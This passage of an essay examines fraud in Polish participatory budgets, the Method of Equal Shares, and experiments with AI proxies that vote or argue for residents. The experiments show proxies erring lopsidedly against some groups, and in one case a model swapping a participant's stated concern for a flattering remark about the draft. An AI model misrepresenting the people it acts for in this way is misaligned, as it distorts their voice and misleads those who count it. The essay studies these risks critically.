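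### Forged ballots, paid canvassers and a football campaign

In November 2024 Elbląg annulled its whole vote and started again. The city's administration told a councillor in a letter that people had used other residents' personal data to fill in paper and online ballots and to forge parents' consent for children (Urząd Miejski w Elblągu, 2024). Earlier votes had produced isolated cases, but the mayor called the scale of this one enormous, though he gave no number. He referred the matter to the police and prosecutors.

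The online system had recorded 11,364 voters when the city closed it. Another 1,728 paper ballots had arrived in the last few days, and staff never entered them. Staff had typed the earlier paper ballots into the system as they came in without marking them as paper, which would have taken almost no effort. The city therefore couldn't tell afterwards how many people had voted online, or discard one kind of ballot and keep the other.

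As the letter points out, the forgeries in Elbląg's vote could also keep people whose data had been misused from voting. If a stranger files a false comment in Ana's name, by contrast, she can still send her own.

Kraków had a smaller scandal in 2016 over a project to buy three gliders and offer training and sightseeing flights. Radio Kraków's *Formuła została zmieniona* describes an online advertisement that offered canvassers 1,000 zł for collecting 215 votes, or roughly one euro a vote. The flying club behind the project said it had paid only for promotion. A man who had signed a list supporting the project at an air show later tried to register to vote and found that somebody had created an account under a misspelled version of his name two days after he signed. He suspected that they had also voted in his name. The city asked anyone with similar doubts to come forward and said it had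 received nothing that would undermine the result. It cut the project to one glider and spent the savings on the next three projects on the list, but it explained this as a shift towards training and flights.

The man supported the project, so a vote for it might have matched his wishes. But he had signed a list to help get the project onto the ballot, and nobody had told him that they would vote on his behalf.

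The largest dispute was over a group of projects called "Football dreams", which won more than 10 million zł in 2025, about a fifth of Kraków's fund. In Radio Kraków's *Aktywiści o krakowskim budżecie obywatelskim*, an activist alleged that unauthorised people had collected ballots, carried them to polling points in bulk and offered rewards to whoever collected the most. The deputy mayor said there was no evidence that anyone had brought in completed ballots on a large scale. He warned against calling the result a swindle, because people had cast the votes and the city had counted them.

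Critics also objected to what the projects would pay for. Gosek-Popiołek (2025), a member of parliament, asked the mayor not to fund them. The rules require every project to be free and open to all residents, but she wrote that earlier football projects had bought equipment that only clubs used and paid for courses on the football association's software. Radio Kraków's *RIO kwestionuje projekt "Piłkarskie marzenia"* reports that the regional audit chamber examined two earlier projects and agreed that they had not been open to everyone.

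The two complaints need different remedies. If someone filled in ballots for people who didn't know about them, the city needs better checks on voters. But a parent who votes for her son's football club is using the vote as the city intended, even if the club told her to. Better identity checks wouldn't stop thousands of parents from doing this, so the city can only limit what a project may buy or change how it turns votes into money.

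Kraków agreed to stamp paper ballots at the polling points, so that campaigners could no longer print their own. It also proposed to stop schools, sports clubs, cultural centres and district councils from campaigning for particular projects. And it would accept ballots with fewer than three choices of each kind, which had previously been invalid. The old rule may have helped organised groups, because a parent who cared only about football still had to fill the other spaces, and a ready-made list would have made that easier.

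The council later adopted new rules requiring proposers to say how many people will take part and how they will recruit them, and in some cases to prove that the project is open to all. An activist quoted in Radio Kraków's *Ogólnodostępność pod lupą* welcomed the changes but said everything would depend on enforcement. By the time the broadcaster's report appeared, the city had also missed its own deadline for publishing a promised audit of the football money.

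The response to Kraków's consultation of residents on its draft rules shows how differently the two procedures attract people. Only 36 individuals and three district councils sent comments. Eight people attended the public meeting, and nobody rang the telephone line.

### Checking who lives in the city

Polish cities choose their own way of checking voters. Many ask for a PESEL, the national identification number. Software can use it to reject a second ballot from the same person, but the number doesn't prove that its owner filled in the ballot, so a forger with a list of names and numbers will pass the check.

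The Polish data protection authority points out in UODO's *Processing of Personal Data in the Participatory Budget Procedure Requires Changes* (2026) that requiring a PESEL number also shuts out some foreign residents and some Polish citizens born abroad, because they don't have one. Courts increasingly hold that cities have no legal basis for demanding the number. The authority's president, Wróblewski (2025), told the deputy ombudsman that no law dealt comprehensively with personal data in these votes, and in 2026 he asked the interior minister for one. The most obvious check against another Elbląg may therefore be legally doubtful.

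Wrocław relies partly on its staff. They hand out paper ballots one at a time and check each voter at the ballot box, according to Wrocławskie Fakty's *Rusza głosowanie na tegoroczne projekty WBO*, and people don't have to be registered in the city. This makes it difficult to deliver a stack of completed ballots, but people have to come in person to vote this way, which is hard for someone who works shifts or can't leave home. (The alternatives for online voters have the same strengths and weaknesses as they do in consultations.)

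### An agent that writes a proposal, and one that fills in a ballot

An AI agent could act for a resident at two points in this process, and the risks at each are quite different. Suppose Ana wants her city's scheme to fund lights on the footpath to the drawbridge. She could describe the path to an agent and have it write the proposal.

Sousa, Vaz and Machado, in *Leveraging AI to Enhance Proposal Development in Participatory Budgeting Processes*, observe that proposals often turn out better when experts advise on them, but that there aren't enough experts. Domingues, Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Scalable e-Participation through LLM-Assisted Proposal Writing and Summarisation*, built a tool that turns informal notes into proposals that comply with a scheme's rules. They tested it on data from real participatory budgets and reported no invented content from one of the models.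 *Leveraging LLMs for Privacy-Aware* tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could predict which proposals would win funding, so that proposers could improve theirs. That might save Ana from a hopeless application, though a tool that relies on past results could also discourage her from proposing an unusual idea.

These are tests of tools. They don't show how many residents already write proposals with AI, or whether voters like the results.

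It shouldn't matter much who wrote Ana's proposal, because nobody treats a proposal as a measure of support. In Kraków she would need signatures from 15 residents, officials would check whether the city could do the work, and voters would then decide whether they wanted it. The agent could mislead those voters by inventing a statistic about accidents on the path, so someone should check the facts. The six generic paragraphs would add little to a consultation, but they might be adequate here if they included the location and cost of the lights.

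The number of proposals is a bigger worry. Częstochowa, a city of about 200,000 people, received 800 proposals in 2024, a number that can be explained without AI. If agents multiplied that figure by ten, officials would have to check the costs and building plots for 8,000 proposals. Prezydent Elbląga's *Zgłoś pomysł w ramach Budżetu Obywatelskiego na rok 2027* requires support from only two neighbours for a district project and five residents for a city-wide one, and lets one person submit several. Kraków recently refused to raise its threshold from 15 signatures to 50 because long experience had shown that 15 was enough, but that experience comes from years when writing a proposal took an evening. A limit on proposals per person would probably be fairer than a much higher threshold, which would favour people who already belong to a club.

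Casting a ballot is different because each voter has a fixed share of the decision. Ana's ballot counts the same whether she spent an evening reading about the projects or one minute, so the city doesn't rely on it as evidence of effort. If she chooses her projects and an agent enters them on the form, the agent is doing clerical work. With 737 projects on the ballot, she might also want it to find the ones near her home. If the agent were biased, she might not notice, since people writing with a biased assistant mostly failed to notice in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. An agent that chose for her would raise a further question about legitimacy, but it could still cast only one ballot unless its operator also had other people's names and numbers.

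### Two ways of counting the same ballots

Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. This can give a small group of voters the whole budget, as happened in Elbląg's city-wide contest in 2026. A school sports complex won with 974 votes, from at most 9% of participants, and used up the entire city-wide fund of 1.5 million zł. A project to neuter stray cats received 972 votes and needed a tenth as much money. The mayor found savings elsewhere and paid for both, partly because the result was so close.

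The Method of Equal Shares divides the budget equally among the voters before it funds anything. Supporters of a project pay for it together out of their shares. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* covers ballots on which people simply approve projects, as well as ballots on which they give points. With simple approval, the method starts with the project that has the most supporters, provided they can afford it, and splits the cost equally among them. It then looks at what everyone has left and repeats the process. (If some supporters run short, the others pay more.)

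Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100,000. Six approve projects A1 and A2, which cost 50,000 each. The other four approve project B, which costs 40,000.

A1 and A2 have six votes each and B has four. If the city goes by vote totals, it funds A1 and A2, and the four people who wanted B get nothing.

Under Equal Shares, each voter has 10,000 to spend. The six supporters of A1 pay about 8,333 each, which leaves them with 10,000 between them, not nearly enough for A2. The other four spend their entire 40,000 on B. The city therefore funds A1 and B.

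Now somebody adds six false ballots for A1 and A2. There are 16 ballots, so each is worth only 6,250. The real and false supporters of A1 and A2 together hold 75,000 and buy A1. B's four supporters voted as before, but they now hold only 25,000, which is 15,000 too little to buy B.

Half of the budget is still unspent, and a city would normally want to use it. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) explains that for leftover money, the Polish town of Wieliczka used software that repeated the calculation with a slightly larger share for every voter each time, until the budget couldn't cover another project or the winners would have cost too much. In the example, the 12 apparent supporters of A2 can afford it once each share reaches 8,334. B's supporters would need 10,000 each, so the rest of the money goes to A2 first.

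| Ballots | Each voter's initial share | Funded by vote total | Funded by Equal Shares with Wieliczka's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real | 10,000 | A1 and A2 | A1 and B |
| 10 real, 3 false | 7,692 | A1 and A2 | A1 and B |
| 10 real, 6 false | 6,250 | A1 and A2 | A1 and A2 |

Three false ballots would also have made B unaffordable at first, but the larger shares would then have covered its cost. With six false ballots, the fair rule produces the same result as the rule it was meant to improve on.

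This doesn't make vote totals safer. Three false ballots for B would give it seven votes to six, and the city would then have to drop A1 or A2. In Elbląg, three more votes for the cats would have put them first. Under vote totals, a forger's influence depends on how close the contest is, and a false bloc that becomes the largest could direct the whole budget. Under Equal Shares, a forger with a tenth of the ballots controls roughly a tenth of the money. That limits the damage, but the money still comes out of real voters' shares. Equal Shares protects a minority from a larger group of voters, but it can't detect whether a group consists of false ballots.

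For a real bloc, such as Kraków's football families, the method does what critics of the 2025 result wanted. The families could still fund projects with their own shares, but to get more they would need support from other voters.

### What happened in Wieliczka and Aarau

Wieliczka was the first place to use the method, for a vote on 1 million zł of environmental projects in April 2023. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, a page by the method's developers, compares the winning projects with those that would have won on vote totals from the same ballots. Under the method, far fewer voters had no influence on the result, and the southern part of the municipality got projects it would otherwise have missed.

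The Swiss city of Aarau followed two months later with 50,000 francs and 33 projects. Of its roughly 22,000 residents, 1,703 voted, including immigrants and people under 18, according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025). Turnout was about 8%, no better than Kraków's. Each voter distributed ten points among the projects. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) reports that Equal Shares funded 17 projects, whereas selecting projects by vote totals would have funded seven, and that every district received some of the money. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025) found that the winning projects represented voters' preferences more broadly, and that citizens preferred proportional methods.

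Seventeen projects for 50,000 francs cost less than 3,000 francs each on average, so Equal Shares may not suit a city that badly needs one expensive project. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* found that in past elections Equal Shares would often have dropped one of the four most popular projects. Nelissen (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, recalculated the results of 35 votes and found that Equal Shares was fairer on every measure he used, with a small reduction in voters' total satisfaction. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues, in *Participatory Budgeting*, also concluded from past elections that Equal Shares would produce considerably fairer results.

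All these comparisons apply a different rule to ballots already cast. Under another rule, campaigners might have proposed cheaper projects, and voters might have spread their points differently. The recalculations also treat every ballot as genuine.

### What consultations could borrow

An agency could keep its open invitation to comment and add a short vote on concerns. Ana would write whatever she liked, with or without AI. After the agency had listed the points people raised, each verified resident could choose the three they most wanted it to address. Voting would require no writing, so a drafting tool would give no advantage, and a campaign could not gain extra votes by sending several letters for one supporter.

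Equal Shares might even be useful here, because officials have limited time. If the agency can hold a hearing on ten topics, it could treat the hearing as a budget and let each participant spend an equal share. The motorists' club would get several topics, and the boat owners would probably get one. If the agency took the ten most popular topics instead, the club might choose them all. But the agency would need to check who was choosing, since false participants would shrink the boat owners' share just as the false ballots shrank B's.

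Some of the smaller precautions would carry over easily to public consultations. An agency can record which platform or organisation delivered each response, so that it doesn't have to discard every response when one source proves unreliable. It can tell campaigns that a signature on a petition does not authorise them to file a comment. It can also stop public bodies from using their own mailing lists to promote one side.

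The fixed share can't apply to evidence. If Ana tells the agency that nurses cross the bridge at 6:40, that fact doesn't become a thousandth as important because 999 other people wrote in. The agency shouldn't limit her to three facts, either. A strict residency rule would also be a mistake, since a boat owner from another county may know more about the tides than anyone who lives beside the bridge.

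The two procedures also need different remedies for fraud. Elbląg could annul its vote because people could fill in a ballot again the following week. An agency that discarded every comment after finding forgeries would lose true information too, and the people who had put the most effort into their comments might not write again. It could instead stop counting the comments but still read them.

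## AI proxies that vote for residents, and whether they could be legitimate

An AI proxy would choose Ana's budget projects without asking her to approve each one. Its choices might be based on an hour-long interview with her, or only on her age and education. Supporters hope that proxies could represent people who never take part, such as the nine in ten residents of Kraków who don't vote on the citizens' budget. Researchers have tested how well proxies' choices match people's, but none of the experiments below gave a proxy a binding vote.

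### Early experiments with AI voters

In an online experiment, 180 university students in Zurich voted on how to spend a hypothetical 60,000 francs on 24 city projects. Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Voting*, had the then current models GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 each fill in the same ballot 180 times. Two people who each picked five projects at random would share about one. Judging by the study's similarity scores, GPT-4 Turbo's ballots shared about one and a half projects with the students' ballots, and a little over two when the researchers told the model each student's district, favourite kinds of project and concern about cost. LLaMA-2 did worse, and without those details its overall ranking of the projects was no closer to the students' than a random one.

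Without the personal details, GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured transport projects, perhaps because the prompt described every voter as a university student. When given those details, it chose projects that matched the student's district and interests more often than the students did. The models also responded to irrelevant features of the ballot. When the researchers reversed the projects' ID numbers, GPT-4 Turbo ranked some of its least popular projects higher. Yet the models could give plausible reasons for their votes, so a student who checked only her own proxy would probably not have noticed a problem.

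Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, used ballots from the 2023 participatory budget in Aarau, together with survey data on three US presidential elections. They gave six language models each voter's background, political interests and attitudes to different kinds of project, and asked for a ballot. They then compared how the person and the model had ordered each pair of options. The average match was 84.5% in the US elections, where there were only two candidates, but 28% in a hypothetical vote held as part of a survey in Aarau and 5.7% in the real one. (Matching is much easier with two options, because a coin toss would be right half the time.)

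The winning projects matched better than the individual ballots did, especially under the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget. When AI voters replaced people, Equal Shares and a similar rule had an average match of 69.9% with the human result, far higher than when projects won on vote totals. This is weak evidence that the AI predicted what those people wanted, because the result under Equal Shares changes little even when most people don't vote. It kept 84% of the winning projects when the researchers removed 80% of the voters.

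Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether proxies could make up for low turnout. They used survey answers to identify the voters who seemed most likely to abstain, because they had little interest in politics, little trust in institutions or weak digital skills. They deleted some of those voters' ballots and let AI vote instead. This restored more of the original result than doing the same for randomly chosen voters. However, all of these voters had cast ballots and filled in surveys, and the researchers needed those ballots to check the AI's votes. Real abstainers may be different, and a city would know much less about them.

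Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, studied 267 Brazilians who volunteered for an online experiment during the 2022 presidential election. The volunteers saw pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes and chose the one they preferred in each pair. The researchers trained six models on half of the volunteers, then tested how well the models predicted the other half's choices from traits such as age, education and political orientation. The four models with reported overall scores were right 69% to 77% of the time. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without.

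The models usually did better than a simple rule that left-wing voters prefer Lula's policies and conservatives prefer Bolsonaro's. They also improved estimates from very small samples. The choices of about 13 people explained only about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with the whole group, but adding AI predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. That is useful for polling, but it doesn't mean that the models represented any particular person well, because errors about individuals can cancel out in a total. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for a full system of this kind, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a later version of the study, still calls the approach promising for research.

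A proxy can also argue for someone. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used discussions among 2,290 people in the UK, in groups of three to five. Each person gave an opinion on a political question, software drafted a joint statement, and each person criticised the draft before the software revised it. The researchers trained models to write the criticisms in a participant's place. By their definition, a proxy represents someone well if the group's final decision is worth as much to the participants as it would have been with her there, even if the proxy doesn't say what she would have said.

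The trained models did well by that standard. The revised statements lost little or no estimated support when a model replaced one person, or even the whole group. But another model made those estimates, and nobody asked the participants. The software that revised the statements also tended to disregard unusual criticisms. If Ana were the only person to object to something, a proxy that never mentioned her objection could therefore score as well under this definition as one that did.

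One participant, for example, accepted a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would make rich people leave. The smaller of the two trained models replaced this concern with a comment that the draft "captures the nuances of the issue well", while the larger one kept it. Jarrett and colleagues say they built these proxies for simulations, to help design better procedures, and don't advocate using them to replace human accountability.

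### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose 2,000 residents have proxies, and 1,100 of them (55%) support a new cycle lane while 900 oppose it. If the proxies vote correctly for 75% of the people on each side, they cast 275 supporters' votes against the lane and 225 opponents' votes for it. Support falls by 50 votes to 1,050, or 52.5%, and the lane still wins. Random variation in the errors would reverse the result only about once in 200 such votes.

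The lane can lose with proxies that are more accurate overall, if they are better at representing one side.

| Proxies right for supporters | Proxies right for opponents | Right overall | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 52.5% | The lane wins |
| 70% | 90% | 79% | 43% | The lane loses |

In the second row, the proxies turn 330 supporters into opponents but only 90 opponents into supporters. The lane loses 240 votes overall and ends up with 860. The average accuracy is higher than in the first row, but the city can't tell from it which side gains from the errors.

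The early experiments give good reason to expect lopsided errors. GPT-4 Turbo's tendency to favour transport would have helped the cycle lane, and the Brazilian models' greater accuracy for liberals could hurt whichever side had more conservatives. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, measured the effect on vote shares directly. They gave two models profiles of people from US election surveys, including their ideology, age, race, gender and education, and compared the predicted votes with the ones those people had reported. For 2012, Llama-3.1-8B got about 79% of the votes right, the same as the proxies in the second row. But it put the Democratic share 8.3 points too low, an error large enough to turn 55% support into 47%.

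A small overall error can also hide larger errors within groups. For 2020, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct about 85% of the time, and its overall count was off by only 3.1 points. But it put the Democratic share 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women, which made the gap between them about three times its real size. Both models put the Democratic share of Native American voters almost 14 points too high, though the survey included only 89 of them. Such errors matter if a council looks at how each group voted, and they could change the result in a district where one group is large.

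Asking Claude five times didn't help, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters. Telling it to avoid under-representing racial groups roughly doubled its error for Native Americans. Leaving gender out of the profile reduced the largest gender error by 42%, but leaving out race made the racial errors worse on average. So a city couldn't make proxies fair just by giving them less personal information or telling them to be fair.

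If the city knew both error rates, it could correct the total. In the second row, 10% of opponents' proxies wrongly vote in favour, so the city would subtract 10 points from the 43% and divide the remaining 33 by 60, the difference between 70% and 10%, to get 55%. But to find the error rates, the city would have to ask a random sample of residents what they wanted, and it could estimate support for the lane from those answers alone.

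### When people shape their own proxies

The models in Qi's study had never interacted with the people they represented, so a proxy that had interviewed Ana ought to do better. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) let 12 people in the UK shape proxies for decisions about household energy. Each participant completed a survey, corrected the proxy's description of them, and tested its answers in an interview. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their proxy represented their preferences well.

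Fell then put new questions to the people and their proxies separately. Some proxies agreed with their owners on nearly everything and others on almost nothing. People sometimes chose "neither", but the proxies never did. On a proposal to slow electric-car charging when there was little renewable power, whenever a proxy and its owner took opposite sides, the proxy was in favor and the owner was against. A sample of 12 people shows little about how common such errors are, but these were one-sided, like the errors that defeated the cycle lane.

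The interviews had not covered electric cars. The proxies filled the gap with general principles, while people thought about needing the car in an emergency. A proxy that votes on new proposals will often face subjects its owner has never discussed with it. (Some of the mismatches may have come from the people, who had few settled views on these questions and might have answered differently on another day.)

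Fell argues that the process encourages too much trust. People correct their proxy until it gets the test questions right, but they never see its mistakes on other questions. They may also adopt an answer as their own because it is flattering or articulate. Sometimes this helps, as when a man who opposed automated control of his appliances realised that he really objected to someone else controlling them. But a city could not treat residents' satisfaction with their proxies as proof that the proxies vote correctly.

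Habermolt, a public website, lets AI proxies take part in discussions while their owners are away. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found in *Habermolt* that opinions written without a fresh interview resembled each other more than those based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 such opinions began with the same four words. Proxies with longer profiles of their owners did not write more distinctive opinions. Interviewing owners on each topic may therefore help, although only 33 opinions were based on such an interview. These interviews also take up much of the time that a proxy is supposed to save.

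Owners can correct or withdraw their proxy's contributions, and they get a weekly email suggesting one to review. Of 91 people whose proxies had submitted an opinion, only eight revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked.

### The case for voting by proxy

Hidalgo, who co-wrote the Brazilian study, has promoted personal proxies since 2018 under the name *augmented democracy*. In a normal election, voters must choose a candidate's whole bundle of policies, even if they dislike some of them. People don't have time to vote on every policy separately, but a proxy might do it for them. Electing a single AI politician is a different idea, and it has gone badly. An "AI mayor" candidate in Tama, near Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018 and only 516 four years later.

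Defenders of proxies can point out that people already delegate. Ana's union negotiates her shifts, a lawyer may write to the council for her, and her councillor votes on the city's budget without asking her. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies the old distinction between delegates and trustees to AI representatives. A *delegate* tries to act as the people she represents would, while a *trustee* follows her own judgement of what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774.

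But a councillor casts one vote under her own name, while a proxy's ballot would be counted as if Ana had cast it. Britain does let voters appoint someone to vote for them, but usually to carry out a choice the voter has made. A proxy that acted as a trustee would be even harder to justify. If it voted against the footpath lights Ana had asked for, that vote could always be defended as serving her long-term interests, and she could not tell a considered judgement from a mistake.

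The other main argument is that proxies could include non-voters in the count. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that results with artificial delegates agree with those under full turnout. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* adds that proxies can bring back projects that would have won if abstainers had voted. This is a serious argument when turnout is below 10%, because those who vote are hardly a fair sample either.

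If nonvoters have to set up their own proxies, many won't, for the same reasons that they don't vote. If the city creates proxies for everybody, it will be casting votes for people who never agreed to it. Some of them will have abstained on purpose. Majumdar and colleagues accept that a proxy would be irrelevant or even unwelcome to such people, and say they are not advocating AI as a substitute for them.

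Voluntary proxies could still help somewhat, since setting one up once is easier than studying 737 projects every year. But if the city mainly wants to know what non-voters think, it can survey a random sample of them and learn their own views. Nobody would mistake the survey for their votes.

### The case against

One objection is that nobody answers for a proxy's mistakes. A union official who ignores the members can lose the next election, and a lawyer who ignores her client can lose her licence. The law could make the company behind the proxy liable, but that would work poorly if it relied on individual claims, because one wrong vote barely harms Ana and she may never find out about it. The harm appears when many votes are added up, as it did in Zurich, so somebody with access to many ballots has to look for it. A regulator or an independent auditor could do this, which means better institutions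 could largely meet the objection.

Another objection is that proxies put a company between citizens and the state. If half of the voters used the same model, an update could change thousands of votes overnight without anyone changing their mind. Gudiño and colleagues hope that competition will limit this danger, because people can switch to another provider. Switching protects against a company that deliberately favours one side, but less against errors that models share. Both models in Qi's study, for example, portrayed men as more Republican than they were. On Habermolt, proxies that ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions as similar to each other as those written by the platform's own proxies.

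Competition would also create a new inequality if some proxies were better advocates than others. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* simulated almost 6,000 discussions in which five AI agents divided a budget. The final budget was closer to what a simulated person wanted if her agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative or asked for exact amounts. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on the other four models, and agents running on Mistral Large had less. In a real discussion, residents who knew how to instruct a proxy, or could afford a better one, might therefore get more of what they wanted. A ballot with a fixed number of choices avoids this problem because being persuasive doesn't give a proxy extra votes.

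A third worry is that a proxy may vote on views it has only inferred. Ana might tell a proxy to vote for more street lighting, and it could guess, perhaps wrongly, that she also wants fewer bridge openings. She can accept this risk by telling it to use its judgement, which isn't irrational if she has little time. But her authorisation shows that she trusts the proxy, not that she wants fewer bridge openings, so a city that counted the vote as her opinion about the bridge would be misreading it. If nobody had asked her to authorise the guesses, the city would have no basis for counting the vote at all.

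The last objection is that people form their views by taking part. John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that public duties teach citizens to weigh interests other than their own. In *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), Carole Pateman argued that people learn to participate by participating. The objection applies even to a perfectly accurate proxy, because it would represent the view Ana held before she heard from the boat owners. Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argued in *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* (2024) that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions, though they could help with the public debate around those decisions.

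There is some weak evidence on this. The pluralistic agents study also had 746 Americans divide budgets for AI safety by three methods. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, let an agent speak for them after an interview, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. People's preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The difference is small, and part of both changes may come from asking people the same question twice. A change in someone's view also does not show that they understand the subject better.

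Participants were most satisfied when they took part themselves. They rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. How accurately they thought their agent had represented them explained almost none of the gap between direct discussion and agents, so more accurate agents might not close it. But participants rated agents nearly as fair as direct discussion, and they split evenly on whether they would rather have an agent or a discussion with other humans.

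Proxies can also change the choices people make. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* cites research in which people acted more fairly in bargaining games when they programmed an agent to play for them. That may be an improvement, but it means even a faithful proxy could produce a different result from the one people would have reached in person.

The best reply to Mill and Pateman is that someone who never votes learns nothing from voting, so a proxy doesn't make her learn less. She might even learn something by reading what it did, though Low and colleagues leave open whether this happens. People who now read the proposals would learn less if they stopped once they had a proxy. None of these experiments measured that loss, but a city could do so by offering proxies to a random half of its residents and comparing how many in each half still voted for themselves.

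*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes using AI to help citizens explain their views and understand each other's, rather than having AI speak for them. It also raises doubts about systems in which people pass their votes to other humans, because voters struggle to judge delegates and influence becomes concentrated in a few of them. Both problems would apply to a popular AI proxy. Helping citizens explain and understand views does less for someone who has no time to take part, but it keeps most of what Mill valued.

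### Conditions for authorising a proxy

Four conditions would address most of these objections, but they need to be much stricter when the proxy's choice is binding than when it is advisory.

| Condition | Advice, as in a consultation | A binding vote, as in participatory budgeting |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit authorisation | The person opts in for named subjects, and the agency labels the response as a proxy's | The person approves the completed ballot |
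| Checkable fidelity | An independent body asks a random sample of owners the same questions and publishes the errors for each side and group | The same check takes place before the vote, and the errors must be too small to change the result |
| Power to revoke | The person can correct or withdraw a response, along with earlier ones based on the same mistake | A vote the person casts herself replaces the proxy's at any time before voting closes |
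| Someone accountable | The provider keeps records and must correct errors | The provider also faces penalties, and a public body can annul the vote and hold it again |

Residents have to actively authorise their proxies' votes. If a city sent Ana her proxy's ballot and counted it unless she objected within a week, it could not tell whether she agreed or had not read the email. Only eight of 91 people made revisions in Habermolt, which suggests that most people would not respond. Requiring Ana to look at the ballot and approve it turns the proxy into an assistant that suggests votes, which is probably right for binding decisions. She still saves the time of searching through hundreds of projects, and the vote is hers. People in Fell's study also began by wanting an agent that advised them and acted only with their explicit permission.

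The fidelity check is still necessary even with her approval, since people tend to accept what an assistant suggests. The owners in the sample should answer before they see the proxy's choice, or they may just agree with it. The city also has to compare the errors with the margin of victory. If proxies cast 10,000 of 40,000 ballots and understate support by 12 points, as in the cycle lane example, the overall result understates support by 3 points. That wouldn't matter in a landslide, but in Elbląg's city-wide contest in 2026, where two votes separated the top two projects, almost any error could have changed the winner.

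Checking proxies also conflicts with the secrecy of the ballot. The provider would know how its customers voted, and a vote buyer could ask to see a proxy's records. An auditor can reduce the first risk by collecting the answers under a code and reporting only totals. The second is harder to prevent, because Ana needs to see the records to correct her proxy, and she can then show them to a buyer.

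Residents can easily revoke a proxy's vote before the deadline, but doing so is useless once the deadline has passed and the city has started to build. A consultation allows more time, but a correction should reach everything the mistake has affected. If the profile Ana's proxy uses wrongly says that she wants fewer bridge openings, the proxy may already have submitted that view to three agencies. Habermolt applies a corrected profile to future contributions but leaves the old ones in place, so its most active users have the most to fix.

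An agency that only wants advice can accept much more uncertainty, as long as it treats a proxy's response as a prediction about a person and keeps it separate from the comments that people approved. Officials can still use these predictions to decide what to investigate. If the proxies of fifty people on the far bank all predict that their owners will object to the bridge's new hours, the agency can call those people and ask.

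## Group statements drafted by AI and judged by the participants

An AI proxy predicts what Ana wants and votes on her behalf. Other systems use similar predictions to draft a statement that a group might agree on, but let the group's members judge the draft. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

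### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system on groups of about five people in the UK. The groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and their members never spoke to each other. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
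2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this to produce several winning statements.
5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same rule picks one.
6. Each person privately criticises it. The system writes revised statements, the participants rank them, and everyone chooses between the best revision and the earlier winner.

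The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares candidate statements in pairs. In a discussion about the drawbridge, the model might draft statement A, which would close the bridge to boats from 7 to 9; B, which would close it from 6:30 to 8:30 with one opening for boats in the middle; and C, which would set no closed hours.

| Participants | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
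| Two motorists | A | B | C |
| Ana | B | A | C |
| Two boat owners | C | B | A |

B beats A by three to two because the boat owners side with Ana, and it beats C by the same margin because the motorists side with her. So B wins, although it is only one person's first choice. The method has a further step for cases in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Nearly identical candidates don't split the vote, which matters when one model has written all 16.

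### What the experiments found

Nearly half of the 5,734 participants helped to train the models. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and were promised a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine's practical advantage is that it took seconds, while the mediators took minutes.

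The criticisms improved the statements. People preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time, though they might have favoured it because they had worked on it. To test this, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms, then showed them revisions from a version of the machine that was given the criticisms and from one that was not. People ranked the revisions that used their criticisms higher.

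Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a four–one split scores 60 points and a three–two split scores 20. The gap grew by about eight points on average, which is equivalent to one person changing sides to turn a three–two split into four–one in about one discussion in five. It did not grow this way among 372 people who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. But views converged to a similar degree when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so mediation may matter more than whether a human or a machine does it.

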